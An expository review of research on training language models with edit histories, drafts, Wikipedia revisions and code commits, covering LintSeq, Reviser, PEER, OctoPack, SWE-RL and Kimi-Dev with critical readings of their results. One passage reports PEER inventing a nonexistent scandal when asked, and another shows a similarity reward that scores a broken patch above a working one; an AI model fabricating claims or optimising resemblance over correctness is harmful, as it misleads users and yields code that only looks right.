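Real histories rarely record work line by line, so some researchers make up histories from finished text. In *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus introduce an algorithm for this called LintSeq. It uses a linter, a program that checks code for errors without running it, and works as follows:

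1. Delete a random line from the program.
2. Run the linter, delete any lines that now cause errors, and repeat until there are no new errors.
3. Go back to step 1 until the program is empty.
4. Reverse the order of the versions and write a diff between each one and the next.

Consider a four-line program:

```
import math
def area(r):
    return math.pi * r ** 2
print(area(3))
```

Suppose LintSeq deletes the last line first. Nothing depends on it, so the rest stays. Next it deletes the "return" line. This leaves a function with no body, which is an error, so LintSeq deletes the "def" line too. Finally it deletes the import. Reversing these deletions gives a history that adds the import, then the whole function, then the line that uses it. If LintSeq had started by deleting the import, it would have had to delete everything else too, and the history would have had a single step.

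Piterbarg and colleagues applied this to about 88,900 programs paired with instructions, making five histories for each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the histories and another on the finished programs, for the same number of training steps. The table gives the share of HumanEval exercises solved, at settings that make the models' output fairly random:

| Model | One attempt: finished programs | One attempt: histories | 50 attempts: finished programs | 50 attempts: histories |
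|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2.6B | 15.3% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 55.5% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 35.2% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 64.2% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3, 14B | 50.2% | 49.7% | 81.4% | 89.6% |

All four models improved when given 50 attempts, but the two larger ones gained nothing with one attempt, which suggests that the models mainly learned from the histories to write more varied programs. The linter also helped, since the scores of two smaller models fell from 6.4% to 4.5% and from 8.4% to 6.0% when Piterbarg and colleagues deleted lines purely at random without it.

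But LintSeq histories contain no mistakes. Each step only adds lines from the finished program, so a model trained only on these histories cannot make edits that require a deletion, as Piterbarg and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are evidence about writing a program in stages, but say little about correction. On HumanEval, the models trained on LintSeq histories wrote more programs that passed the tests than the models trained on whole programs did, but their finished programs also had more linter errors.

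Andrejev also used invented steps, inspired by LintSeq, but got the opposite result. This is probably because, as Andrejev suggests, a model writing a new program has little to break, while a misplaced edit to an existing file can damage working code.

An invented history can include errors if it starts from a bad text instead of a blank page. In *Second Thoughts are Best* (2022), Liu, Jia and colleagues built chains of edits that turn responses that violate human values into acceptable ones. Each training example has a situation, a bad response and a good response. In one, Sally finds a bracelet in her mother's drawer. In the bad response she takes it without asking, and in the good one she asks to borrow it.

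An algorithm turns the bad response into the good one by inserting, deleting and replacing tokens. Each operation has a weight, and the algorithm finds the chain of edits with the lowest total weight. Varying the weights gives several chains for the same pair. A program then puts the edits into words, such as "deleting 'takes'", and the model learns to write the edits followed by the good response.

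The model, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, tended to produce acceptable but generic responses. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for fitting the situation. On a dataset called Moral Stories, people rated from 1 to 7 how far the edits brought responses into line with human values. The added stage raised the average rating from 3.80 to 4.85. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 4.20 with nearly four times as many parameters.

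These chains do contain errors, but the errors come from a dataset, not from the model. Every chain also begins with a response already labelled as bad, so the model isn't trained to decide whether a response needs changing. Liu and colleagues therefore demonstrated external correction.

### Training a model to backspace

Diab's Reviser comes closer to self-correction, because it can delete a word it has just written. Its only actions are to insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to the left of the cursor, and stop. A separate program carries out the actions and blocks invalid ones, such as deleting part of the user's prompt. To write "Hi, how are you?", for example, the model might insert "how are you?", move back four tokens, insert "Hi" and a comma, and stop. The model reads only its past actions, so it has to work out the current text from them.

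Diab trained models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One version, Reviser-Edit, learned to revise drafts. Some of its training pairs came from real revisions, but for many others, larger language models wrote faulty "earlier drafts" of clean paragraphs. For comparison, Diab trained an ordinary model of the same size to rewrite the whole text from left to right, using the same examples in the same order but starting from a different pretrained model.

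The main measure was SARI, which compares the edited text with the original and a human reference. It separately scores how well the words the model added, kept and deleted match the reference, then averages the three scores on a scale from 0 to 100. On CoEdIT, a set of editing tasks, Reviser-Edit scored 7.2 points higher than the matched rewriter at the smaller size and 4.5 points higher at the larger, and it needed a third as many steps.

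Reviser-Edit's advantage came mostly from changing less text. SARI gives credit for keeping the right words, so copying the input unchanged scores 57.9 on CoEdIT. Reviser-Edit's lead comes from tasks that ask for more neutral wording, where the rewriter changed text it should have kept. On those tasks, the rewriters scored 49.0 and 57.2, Reviser-Edit scored 66.5 and 68.7, and copying the input scored 69.1. Both kinds of model beat copying on grammar tasks, where the rewriter's corrections were more accurate than Reviser-Edit's.

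Diab also gave the models reference texts that needed no further editing. Reviser-Edit left 31–33% of the CoEdIT texts unchanged, compared with 41–48% for the rewriter, even though about 17% of the training examples needed no change.

A separate version of Reviser learned to continue a text and correct slips along the way. The training texts came from the web, and Diab invented the order in which they were written. Before each token, there was a 5% chance that the imagined writer would type a wrong one, taken from within four positions in the same text, and immediately delete it. In "The parcel arrived on Tuesday", the writer might type "on" after "parcel", delete it and then type "arrived". Diab masked each wrong token.

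To find out what the models had learned, Diab inserted a token into each of 400 unfinished texts, as if the model had just typed it, and measured the probability that the next action would be a deletion.

| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| Repeat of the token before it | 0.85–0.87 |
| Token from the nearby text, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| Random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| Plausible substitute chosen by GPT-2 | 0.05 |
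| Correct token | 0.01–0.04 |

The models were good at detecting repeated tokens but hardly more likely to delete a plausible substitute than a correct token. The test is a little unfair, since GPT-2 gave 46% of its substitutes a higher probability than the original token, and many were acceptable. But even substitutes to which GPT-2 gave a very low probability had only a 7–9% chance of deletion.

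The planted tokens weren't the models' own errors, but the models also deleted tokens when writing freely. Nearly all of the 68,526 deletions that Diab counted removed the token written just before, and 94% were followed by a different token. GPT-2 assigned the replacement a higher probability about 70% of the time. The models were in a sense correcting themselves without an outside signal. But the higher probabilities are weak evidence of better writing, because the deleted tokens were mostly improbable and almost any new token would tend to score higher. The finished texts were no less repetitive than those of a model that never deleted anything.

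Training on more plausible mistakes didn't solve the problem. When GPT-2 supplied the wrong tokens for training, the probability of deletion was only 0.10 for a repeated token and 0.09 for a random one. One likely reason is that the text so far often gives no sign that a plausible word is wrong. If a meeting is on Wednesday and the model writes "The meeting is on Tuesday", nothing in the sentence reveals the mistake, though a later mention of the date might.

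Diab tried delaying the deletion by one token, by three, or until the end of the text. The resulting models wrote worse text, with perplexities of 29 to 35 compared with 25.6. The planted-token test measured only immediate deletions, so it couldn't show whether the models had learned to go back and fix a mistake later.

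## Training on Wikipedia edits and drafts

Invented mistakes are easy to produce, but they may not resemble the ones people make. Anyone can download every saved version of every Wikipedia article, so researchers turned to it early for real corrections. The experiments from 2018 to 2023 used models that are tiny and outdated by today's standards, but they are still useful because several compared a model trained on edits with a similar model trained without them.

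### Small edits and grammar correction

*WikiAtomicEdits* (Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018) collected 26 million insertions and 17 million deletions in eight languages. Each edit adds or removes one unbroken phrase in a sentence, as when an editor inserts "in 1949" into "She died from an illness". Few of these edits correct a mistake. In a sample of 100 English insertions, 43 added new information, 24 made a claim more precise, 11 changed how the sentence referred to someone or something, and 9 improved the grammar or flow. The remaining 13 were spam or other bad edits.

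Faruqui and colleagues tested whether a model learns something from real edits that it doesn't learn from finished text. They trained two copies of the same model to suggest a phrase for a marked point in a sentence, one on 23 million real edits and the other on 23 million artificial ones, made by cutting phrases out of finished Wikipedia sentences. When tested on real insertions, the copy trained on real edits had the human editor's phrase among its ten best guesses for 13.1% of sentences, compared with 8.0% for the copy trained on artificial edits. Both had trained on Wikipedia sentences, so familiarity with the encyclopedia can't easily explain the difference. But the test measures how well a model guesses what Wikipedia editors will add, not how well it finds errors.

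The largest public training set for grammar correction, Lang-8, had only 1.9 million sentences. Lichtarge, Alberti and colleagues (2019), in *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction*, extracted 170 million sentence pairs from Wikipedia's page histories. To limit the share of data from heavily edited pages, they took only log₁.₅(n) pairs of neighbouring versions from a page with n revisions, or about 17 pairs from a page with 1,000 revisions. They extracted matching passages from each pair, discarded 99% of the unchanged passages, and added some random spelling mistakes to the older text.

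They did little other filtering, and the vast majority of the remaining edits were not grammar fixes. One of their examples only removes the words "a cadastral division" from a sentence about a county in Queensland.

For comparison, they made a second set of about the same size by translating clean Wikipedia sentences into French, German, Japanese or Russian and back again, which introduces errors. They trained a model on each set, fine-tuned it on Lang-8, and tested it on CoNLL-2014, a benchmark of writing by non-native speakers. The score was

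F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's changes that match the human annotators' corrections, and recall is the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made. The formula gives precision more weight, which increases the penalty for needless changes.

| First training stage | F₀.₅ before Lang-8 | F₀.₅ after Lang-8 |
|---|---|---|
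| None | – | 31.7 |
| Wikipedia revisions | 46.1 | 55.8 |
| Errors from translation | 35.2 | 56.0 |

Training first on Wikipedia revisions raised the final score by 24 points, but so did training first on artificial errors. The artificial set depended partly on the page histories, since Lichtarge and colleagues used them to find common mistakes, such as "should of" for "should have", and inserted these into the translated sentences. Even so, having many pairs of wrong and right sentences seems to have mattered more than whether people had made the mistakes.

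Training on real revisions gave clearly better results before fine-tuning, although the model also learned to make edits unrelated to grammar. For example, it shortened "which is RFID for short" to "(RFID)", which is a sensible edit for an encyclopedia but not a correction. After fine-tuning on Lang-8, it kept the phrase and added commas.

### Labelling the purpose of an edit

If most edits aren't corrections, it might help to tell the model what each edit is for. Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, built a dataset called IteraTeR from Wikipedia articles, Wikinews stories and the abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv. It contains 31,631 document revisions with about 197,000 edits. Human annotators labelled 4,018 of the edits by intention:

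| Intention | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | "made the paper better than before" becomes "improved the paper" | 40% |
| Fluency | "markt" becomes "market" | 23% |
| Changed meaning | An accuracy of "78%" becomes "83%" | 22% |
| Coherence | "therefore" joins two sentences | 10% |
| Style | The writer adds "awfully" | 3% |
| Other | Unrecognisable edits | 1% |

These labels don't single out factual errors. The change from 78% to 83% might correct a typing mistake or report a better result from a new experiment, but gets the same label either way. The categories are also hard to apply. Even after linguists had relabelled the disputed edits, agreement among annotators was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

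Du and colleagues trained a classifier on the human labels and used it to label the rest of the dataset. They then trained three kinds of revision model with and without the labels. The labels raised results by 2.4 to 3.4 points on SARI, which scores added, kept and deleted words. Part of this gain probably came from including in the model's input a label for the kind of change the human editor had made. A model revising on its own would have to predict what kind of change to make.

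The models were also poor editors. When evaluators compared 30 revisions by the best model with the human versions, they preferred the human version 83% of the time and the model's 7%. *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022) describes a successor system that first marks the passages that need work and then edits only those. The paper's evaluators rated the results above the human edits.

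Automatic scores on IteraTeR are difficult to interpret. In Du and colleagues' test, copying the input unchanged scored 29.5 on SARI, and every model trained on the full dataset beat it. In Diab's 2026 test, copying scored 66.7 and no model beat it. The two tests presumably calculated SARI differently. Human edits aren't a perfect standard either. Linguists who judged 120 of them found that fluency edits usually improved a sentence but style edits made it slightly worse on average, so editors' changes may be an unreliable reward for good writing.

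### PEER's loop of plan, edit and explanation

A label such as "clarity" says little about what to change. Schick and colleagues replaced labels with short plans in ordinary words. PEER stands for "Plan, Edit, Explain, Repeat", and the insertion of "in 1949" can show how it works:

1. The model receives the sentence "She died from an illness" and up to three documents with background information. One of them might be an obituary from 1949.
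2. It writes a plan, such as "add year of death". A user can also supply the plan.
3. It writes the new text, "She died in 1949 from an illness", and can cite the obituary.
4. It explains the edit, perhaps with "added year from obituary".
5. The new sentence becomes the old text for the next round. The loop stops when the text no longer changes or when it reaches a set limit.

The model produces the plan and the new text as one sequence of tokens, so the probability of the whole step has two factors:

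p(plan, new text | old text, documents) = p(plan | old text, documents) × p(new text | old text, documents, plan)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the plan "add year of death" and, given that plan, a probability of 0.4 to the new sentence. The probability of the step is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If a user supplies the plan, the probability is 0.4, because the model predicts only the new sentence.

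Schick and colleagues trained the model on about five million Wikipedia edits, after removing reverted edits and those made by bots. To make up for poor edit summaries and missing sources, they trained four variants of PEER, three of which exist to fill gaps in the data:

| Variant | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| PEER-Edit | Old text, documents | Plan, new text |
| PEER-Undo | New text, documents | Plan, old text |
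| PEER-Explain | Old text, new text, documents | Explanation |
| PEER-Document | Old text, new text, plan | A document that would support the edit |

To replace a poor summary, PEER-Explain writes several candidates, and a program keeps the one that makes the real edit most probable according to PEER-Edit. The plan "add 'in 1949'" would score higher than "add year of death" because it contains the words that the edit adds. Schick and colleagues therefore required 80% of the generated plans to share no words with the edit.

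PEER-Undo generates edit histories for texts that have none. Given a finished question from a gardening forum, it predicts the version before the last edit, which might lack a detail about the soil. PEER-Edit then trains on the pair in reverse to learn how to improve gardening questions. The plans PEER-Undo generated didn't match its changes, so PEER-Explain rewrote them all.

Schick and colleagues tried training on invented edits for Wikinews and seven forums from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. These sites keep edit histories, but PEER's training data included only finished texts from them, so the real edits could be used for testing. The overlap between the model's changes and the human editor's rose from 4.4% to 8.1% on the gardening forum, from 6.8% to 11.6% on the politics forum and from 21.3% to 23.3% on Wikinews, and it improved on the other five forums too. They did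 not train a comparison model on the same forum texts without the invented edits, so some of the gain may come from exposure to how people write on those sites.

To see how much the plans and documents helped, Schick and colleagues trained versions of PEER without them and counted how often each one exactly reproduced a Wikipedia edit:

| What the model receives besides the old text | Exact matches |
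|---|---|
| Plan and documents | 23.1% |
| Plan only | 19.8% |
| Documents only | 18.0% |
| Neither | 13.5% |

The last row has the lowest result and is the closest to a model checking a text unaided. A plan taken from a human editor's summary is a strong hint that something needs to change, and often a hint about what. The documents are also a hint, because the search engine found them using the new version of the text, which doesn't exist in ordinary use.

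Exact matches are a harsh test, since there are many good ways to edit a paragraph. Schick and colleagues therefore also compared PEER with other models on six editing tasks, giving every model the same short instruction for each task. The strongest rival was InstructGPT, here in a version with 175 billion parameters. The table averages the SARI scores for the 3-billion-parameter PEER trained on generated plans:

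| Tasks | PEER | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, simplification and IteraTeR | 43.1 | 45.3 |
| Neutral wording, updating an article and adding a sentence | 44.1 | 33.5 |
| All six | 43.6 | 39.4 |

PEER did better overall than InstructGPT with about a sixtieth of the parameters, but its lead comes entirely from the second group of tasks, which are typical work for a Wikipedia editor. InstructGPT was slightly ahead on the first group.

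### Learning to edit or getting used to Wikipedia

A model trained on Wikipedia edits may do well because it has learned to edit or because its training included a lot of Wikipedia text. Marrese-Taylor, Reid and Solano (2023) tried to show the former in *Edit Aware Representation Learning via Levenshtein Prediction*, which they presented at a workshop on negative results. They continued training RoBERTa, a model for analysing text, on Wikipedia edits. The resulting model, EARL, received both versions of a sentence and had to label each changed token with the type of edit. Between "My name is John" and "My last name is Wayne", for example, "last" is an insertion and "Wayne" is a replacement.

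EARL learned to do this very well. Marrese-Taylor and colleagues then fine-tuned EARL and the original RoBERTa on three other tasks:

| Task | RoBERTa | EARL, 114,000 edits | EARL, 23 million edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (accuracy, %) | 94.5 | 94.9 | 94.5 |
| Sorting Wikipedia edits into acceptable ones, spam, vandalism and attacks (F1, %) | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| Judging a learner's level from a grammar correction (F1, %) | 54.0 | 53.4 | 54.5 |

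Every score changed by less than one point, and training on 200 times as many edits made almost no difference. When Marrese-Taylor and colleagues kept the models' parameters fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, EARL was better at paraphrases (63.8% versus 58.1%) but worse at the other two tasks. They couldn't tell whether the gains they found came from learning about edits or from the similarity between the training text and the test text.

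EARL's training task may have been too easy. A model that sees both versions can find the changes by comparing them, as a diff program does, which doesn't require understanding why someone made them. PEER and the grammar models had the harder task of producing the new version from the old one, so EARL's failure is only weak evidence against them. It does show the need for a comparison like Faruqui and colleagues', in which a second model trains on similar text but not on real edits.

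### Drafts and keystrokes

Drafts and keystroke logs, which record a writer's own changes, are much scarcer than Wikipedia edits, and researchers have only begun to train on them. In their survey *Making Revisions Understandable*, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) observe that researchers often treat revisions as isolated edits, and they list modelling the whole sequence as future work.

The clearest training results come from ScholaWrite, a log of ten graduate students writing papers. Le and colleagues first trained models to predict what a writer would do next, such as write new text or improve clarity. They measured performance with weighted F1, which combines precision and recall and counts common activities more heavily. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.04 to 0.64 for BERT, a small model for analysing text, but only from 0.12 to 0.13 for the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 scored 0.41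 without fine-tuning. Writing new text accounts for 57% of the logged actions, so a program that always predicted it would score about 0.42. GPT-5 did no better than this baseline, but the fine-tuned BERT did, so it learned something about the students' habits.

Le and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to carry out the students' edits. The model received the writer's intention and the text before an action, then produced the text after the action. The similarity between its output and the real result rose from 0.64 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a single logged action changes very little text, so a model that copied its input would probably score almost as well.

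Diab used keystroke data differently, to choose the order in which a small model learned to write text. One order was based on statistics from CoAuthor, a collection of logged writing sessions. The CoAuthor writers rarely jumped around in the text, and models trained on their habits moved the cursor only one to three times per 100 tokens. These models' text had a perplexity of 17.0 or 18.6, depending on how Diab imitated the writers, compared with 16.3 for a model that wrote strictly from left to right. Imitating the order in which people write brought no clear benefit, although Diab used only general patterns from the logs, not the recorded edits.

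Other recent studies use these records without training on them. Zafar, Minhas and colleagues (2025), in *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, logged twenty students' typing and gave a language model both the logs and the finished essays. The students preferred the resulting feedback. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) evaluates how people edit abstracts written by people and by AI.

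### Models that reread their own output

Most of these tests used text that the model had not written itself. Several studies let a model revise its own output, but none counted how many errors the model fixed or how many new ones it introduced.

Lichtarge and colleagues ran their grammar model repeatedly, using each output as the next input, until it made no more changes. The model took four rounds to turn "this is nto the pizzza that i ordering" into "This is not the pizza that I ordered." Repeated passes raised the fine-tuned model's score from 52.8 to 55.8. In the pizza example, though, every error came from the original sentence. The later rounds fixed errors that the earlier ones had missed, so this was still external correction.

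Repeated editing also requires a way to decide when to stop. Du and colleagues let two models revise documents until they made no more changes, with a limit of ten rounds. One stopped after 2.6 rounds on average, compared with 1.6 for the human writers, while the other continued until it reached the limit.

Schick and colleagues found that extra rounds of editing could make the results much worse. When PEER edited each text three times, its SARI score rose from 59.0 to 63.3 on grammar and from 33.2 to 36.1 on simplification. On making wording neutral, the score fell from 56.6 to 45.2, and the share of exact matches dropped from 32.7% to 12.4%. Removing bias often requires changing only a word or two. After PEER had made that change, it received the same instruction in the second and third rounds and apparently went on to alter wording that was already fine.

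PEER also wrote 400 introductions to Wikipedia articles from scratch, so all the text it revised was its own. Without human plans, it scored slightly lower than a comparison model that wrote each introduction in one pass (37.7 to 38.4 on a measure of word overlap with the real article). It scored higher on an automatic measure of faithfulness to the source documents (40.6 to 38.7). Writing in steps may have kept PEER closer to its sources, but only the finished introductions were scored, so it is unclear whether PEER corrected false statements or just made fewer of them.

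In the longest test, Le and colleagues compared the original Llama with a version fine-tuned on ScholaWrite. Each model revised four abstracts from published papers 100 times, always working on its own latest version. The fine-tuned model switched between activities more as a person would, using about ten kinds of edit compared with seven for the original. But three human evaluators judged that it made the edit it had announced in only 16 of 100 rounds on average, compared with 38 for the original, and all three preferred the original for fluency and coherence.

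In the one clear case of a model correcting its own false statement, a demonstration, PEER was writing an introduction about itself when a user instructed it to "Add info on the scandal". There was no scandal, so PEER made one up about internet censorship. In the next round, with no instruction from the user, it wrote the plan "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the passage. This counts as self-correction because nobody had pointed out that the claim was false. But it is a single example, and Schick and colleagues chose the best of three outputs by hand at each step. The claim was also easy to catch because it had no citation, and PEER was trained on Wikipedia, where editors often remove unsourced statements. An invented scandal with a plausible citation would have been a harder test. PEER's plan, much like an ordinary edit summary, described the problem but didn't mention that PEER had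 caused it.

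## Training code models on commits and pull requests

Researchers can check a model's code edits by running tests, which they can't do for edits to an encyclopedia article or an essay. They have used commits and pull requests as examples to imitate in fine-tuning, as a standard for scoring a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning, and as text to predict in midtraining.

### Commit messages as instructions

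A commit message such as "Fix the loop that skips the first price" reads much like a request to a coding assistant. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this resemblance in *OctoPack* to turn commits into training data. Their model receives the old version of a file, with the commit message as an instruction, and learns to write the new version.

OctoPack filtered CommitPack, whose commits each change a single file, to keep only those with messages that looked like instructions. Each message had to be at least five words long and start with a verb from a list, such as "Add", "Fix" or "Remove". Messages containing "I've" or "I'm" were also dropped. That rule makes sense for selecting instructions, but it would remove a message like "Fix the crash I've just caused", one of the few places where a programmer might admit a mistake. About a fifth of the remaining Python commits were bug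 fixes.

The team fine-tuned StarCoder, a code model with 16 billion parameters, on 5,000 of these commits and 8,587 chat dialogues, few of which contained code. The resulting model, OctoCoder, saw only 2.2 million tokens in fine-tuning. To test it, they took the 164 exercises in HumanEval and put one bug by hand into the solution to each, in six programming languages. One function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Its buggy version leaves out the absolute value, so it treats a difference of −1 as smaller than 0.5. The repair changes one line:

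```
- distance = elem - elem2
+ distance = abs(elem - elem2)
```

Each model received the faulty function, the tests and an instruction to fix the bug. OctoCoder fixed an average of 27.0% of the bugs across the six languages, and StarCoder fixed 13.4%. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, fixed 47.8%.

To find out how much of the improvement came from the commits, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder on several combinations of data and tested each version on the Python bugs:

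| Fine-tuning data | Python bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| Dialogues | 23.1% |
| Dialogues and coding instructions written by StarCoder | 24.9% |
| Dialogues and examples from existing code datasets | 28.4% |
| Dialogues and commits | 30.4% |

The table supports a more modest conclusion than Muennighoff and colleagues' claim that the commit data is critical for bug fixing. Dialogues alone account for about two-thirds of the gain, presumably because they taught StarCoder to follow instructions. Adding commits raised the score by another 7.3 points, while adding examples from existing code datasets instead raised it by 5.3, a difference of about three exercises out of 164.

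StarCoder could also fix more bugs than the 13.4% it fixed when given chat instructions. Its pretraining data had included some commits, each written as the old code, the message and the new code. When the team presented the bugs in that format, StarCoder fixed 30.5% without any fine-tuning, more than OctoCoder did. Fine-tuning therefore seems mainly to have made an existing skill available to users who ask in ordinary words.

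A smaller experiment gives no sign that StarCoder got the skill from the commits in its pretraining data. The team pretrained a model with 1.1 billion parameters entirely on commits, for 131 billion tokens, and compared it with a model of the same design trained on as much ordinary code. The model trained on commits fixed 3.2% of the Python bugs and the other model fixed 6.5%, while their scores in JavaScript and Java differed by about one percentage point. Both models were probably too small for a good test, and the one trained on commits had to learn three more programming languages than the other.

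Fixing a function was also harder than writing one. GPT-4 wrote 86.6% of the Python functions correctly from a description but repaired only 47.0% of the buggy ones when given the tests. Given the description instead of the tests, it repaired 88.4%, perhaps because it could ignore the faulty code and start again.

A common failure was to return the buggy function unchanged. A model that has learned to copy most of a file can easily copy the bug too. Other attempts, including some by GPT-4, introduced a new bug. Repairs that required deleting code were the hardest. In one exercise, the function should return the decimal part of a number, but the faulty version adds 1 to it, so the model only has to remove "+ 1.0". OctoCoder fixed 16.9% of such bugs, compared with 24.4% of bugs where code was missing and 42.0% of bugs with a wrong operator, such as "equals" instead of "less than". The training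 commits may have offered little practice at deletion, since the average file in them grew from 59 words to 78. But WizardCoder, whose developers fine-tuned it on text from OpenAI's models instead of commits, fixed even fewer of the bugs that required deletion, 11.0%.

OctoCoder's training loss covered the old code as well as the new. When the team masked the old code and the commit message in the loss, the Python bug-fixing score went from 30.4% to 29.8%. That change is too small to mean much, so masking apparently made no difference with so little fine-tuning.

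### Rewarding similarity to the merged patch

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) let the model write its own patch (a set of changes to the code) and used the programmer's patch only to score it. They collected 11 million pull requests from GitHub and trained on ones that fixed a bug described in a linked issue. The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, received the issue, the full text of the files that the programmer had changed, and some related files that needed no change. In earlier experiments, models trained without these extra files had learned to edit every file they saw.

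Each training step used 32 issues, and the model made 16 attempts at each. Training then made the attempts that scored above the average for their issue more likely. The reward rule was:

- −1 if the edit was in the wrong format
- otherwise, the similarity between the model's patch and the merged patch, from 0 to 1

A standard Python function calculates the similarity:

similarity = 2 × (number of matching characters) / (total characters in both patches)

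This rule needs no tests, so it works for any pull request, including those whose code is difficult to run. But it measures resemblance instead of correctness. Take the loop in utils.py that skips the first price. Suppose the merged patch changes its starting number from 1 to 0, and each patch consists of just the old line and the new one:

| New loop written by the model | Works? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
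| `for i in range(0, len(prices)):` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `for i in range(2, len(prices)):` | No, it skips two prices | 0.99 |
| `for i in range(len(prices)):` | Yes | 0.98 |

The reward scores the broken loop higher than the working alternative, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it may discourage solutions that work equally well but look different. They also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other correctly formatted answer. The model hardly ever reproduced a programmer's patch exactly, so the average reward stayed close to zero throughout training, and the model learned less about repair than it did with partial credit.

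The trained model resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time for a model with under 100 billion parameters. For each issue it wrote 500 patches, and a program chose one using tests, some of which the model had written. With 20 patches per issue, it resolved 33.6%.

To isolate the effect of training on repair, Wei and colleagues gave each model the right files and a single attempt. They included a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned on examples built from the same pull requests:

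| Model | Edits in the right format | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama after fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama after reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original Llama came from learning the edit format. When the original model produced a valid edit, it resolved the issue 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the model after reinforcement learning. The original model may have produced valid edits mainly for easier issues, so the gap doesn't show that training made the model worse at repair. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is more informative because both models nearly always got the format right. The reinforcement learning model resolved 26 more of the 500 issues, a difference of 5.2 percentage points.

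### Gains outside bug fixing

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on five kinds of task that they hadn't used in reinforcement learning. They report that the model improved on all five, while the fine-tuned version got worse on average:

| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using code libraries, two tests | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
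| Predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The results are good but less striking than the summary suggests. Scores for using libraries did not change after reinforcement learning, so the model improved on four kinds of task, and only slightly on general knowledge. In mathematics, most of the 10.5-point gain came from writing the answer in the required format. When the team also accepted another common format, the gain fell to 2.8 points.

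Whether the model declined overall after fine-tuning also depends on how strictly the mathematics tasks are scored. With the five kinds of task weighted equally, its average score fell by 1.3 points under strict scoring and rose by 0.7 under lenient scoring. But it clearly got worse at writing functions and using libraries.

Both models learned from pull requests, so this comparison is evidence for the training method, not for the claim that pull requests teach general reasoning. The evidence is imperfect because the two models saw different text. For the fine-tuning examples, the team showed Llama the merged patch and asked it to write out reasoning that led there, then mixed the results with general coding and chat data. Reasoning written with the answer in view probably contains few wrong turns. In reinforcement learning, the model never saw the merged patch and had to work out a solution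 itself.

The gains could be credited to the pull requests only if the same reinforcement learning on other data, such as mathematics problems, produced smaller gains, and Wei and colleagues did not run this comparison. They point out that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained mainly on mathematics and competitive programming, developed similar reasoning habits. This suggests that practice on hard, scored problems matters more than where the problems come from. The strongest evidence that the pull requests helped is the large gain in predicting what a program does, which appeared with both training methods. Repairing code requires working out what it does, so pull requests could plausibly teach this skill, although the fine-tuned model had also trained on other code.

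Wei and colleagues also describe "aha moments" in which the model reconsiders its assumptions. In their example, it identifies a line of code as the likely problem, writes "But wait", and then places the problem elsewhere. This would be a kind of self-correction, but the evidence consists of a few selected excerpts. The team didn't measure how often such moments occurred before and after training, or how often the second thought was better than the first. The training prompt also allowed the model to think as casually and at as much length as it liked, which may explain some of the style.

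### Midtraining on pull requests

Midtraining uses far more of the record than fine-tuning does. In a side experiment, Wei and colleagues midtrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pull requests formatted as conversations. The model was trained to write the commits, with the issue and the reviewers' comments as context. When a developer had fixed a commit after a reviewer objected, the conversation gave the model an example of someone correcting their own work in response to outside feedback. After fine-tuning, the model resolved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but the team noticed that its general abilities had declined. They didn't report results for a version without midtraining, so the contribution of midtraining is unknown.

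Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, midtrained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 150 billion tokens, from three sources:

- 50 billion tokens of pull requests, each reduced to its final set of changes
- 20 billion tokens of pull requests with their commits in order, so that the model sees how the developer got there
- 20 billion tokens written largely by other models, which the team used four times over

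More than half of the training data was therefore synthetic. Some of it imitates an AI agent that opens the wrong file. The team inserted lines such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file" after the agent looks at the file, to strengthen what they call self-reflection. When a model trained on this data generates a remark about having looked in the wrong place, it may be reproducing one of these lines, so such remarks are poor evidence of what it learned from programmers.

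When Yang and colleagues midtrained Kimi-Dev, its scores on SWE-bench Verified rose steadily as training went from 50 to 150 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 and applied reinforcement learning. They based the reward on test results, so a patch that failed the tests would receive none, however closely it resembled the merged patch. The final model resolved 60.4% of the issues when it wrote 40 patches and 40 tests per issue, and 48.0% when it wrote one patch and one test.

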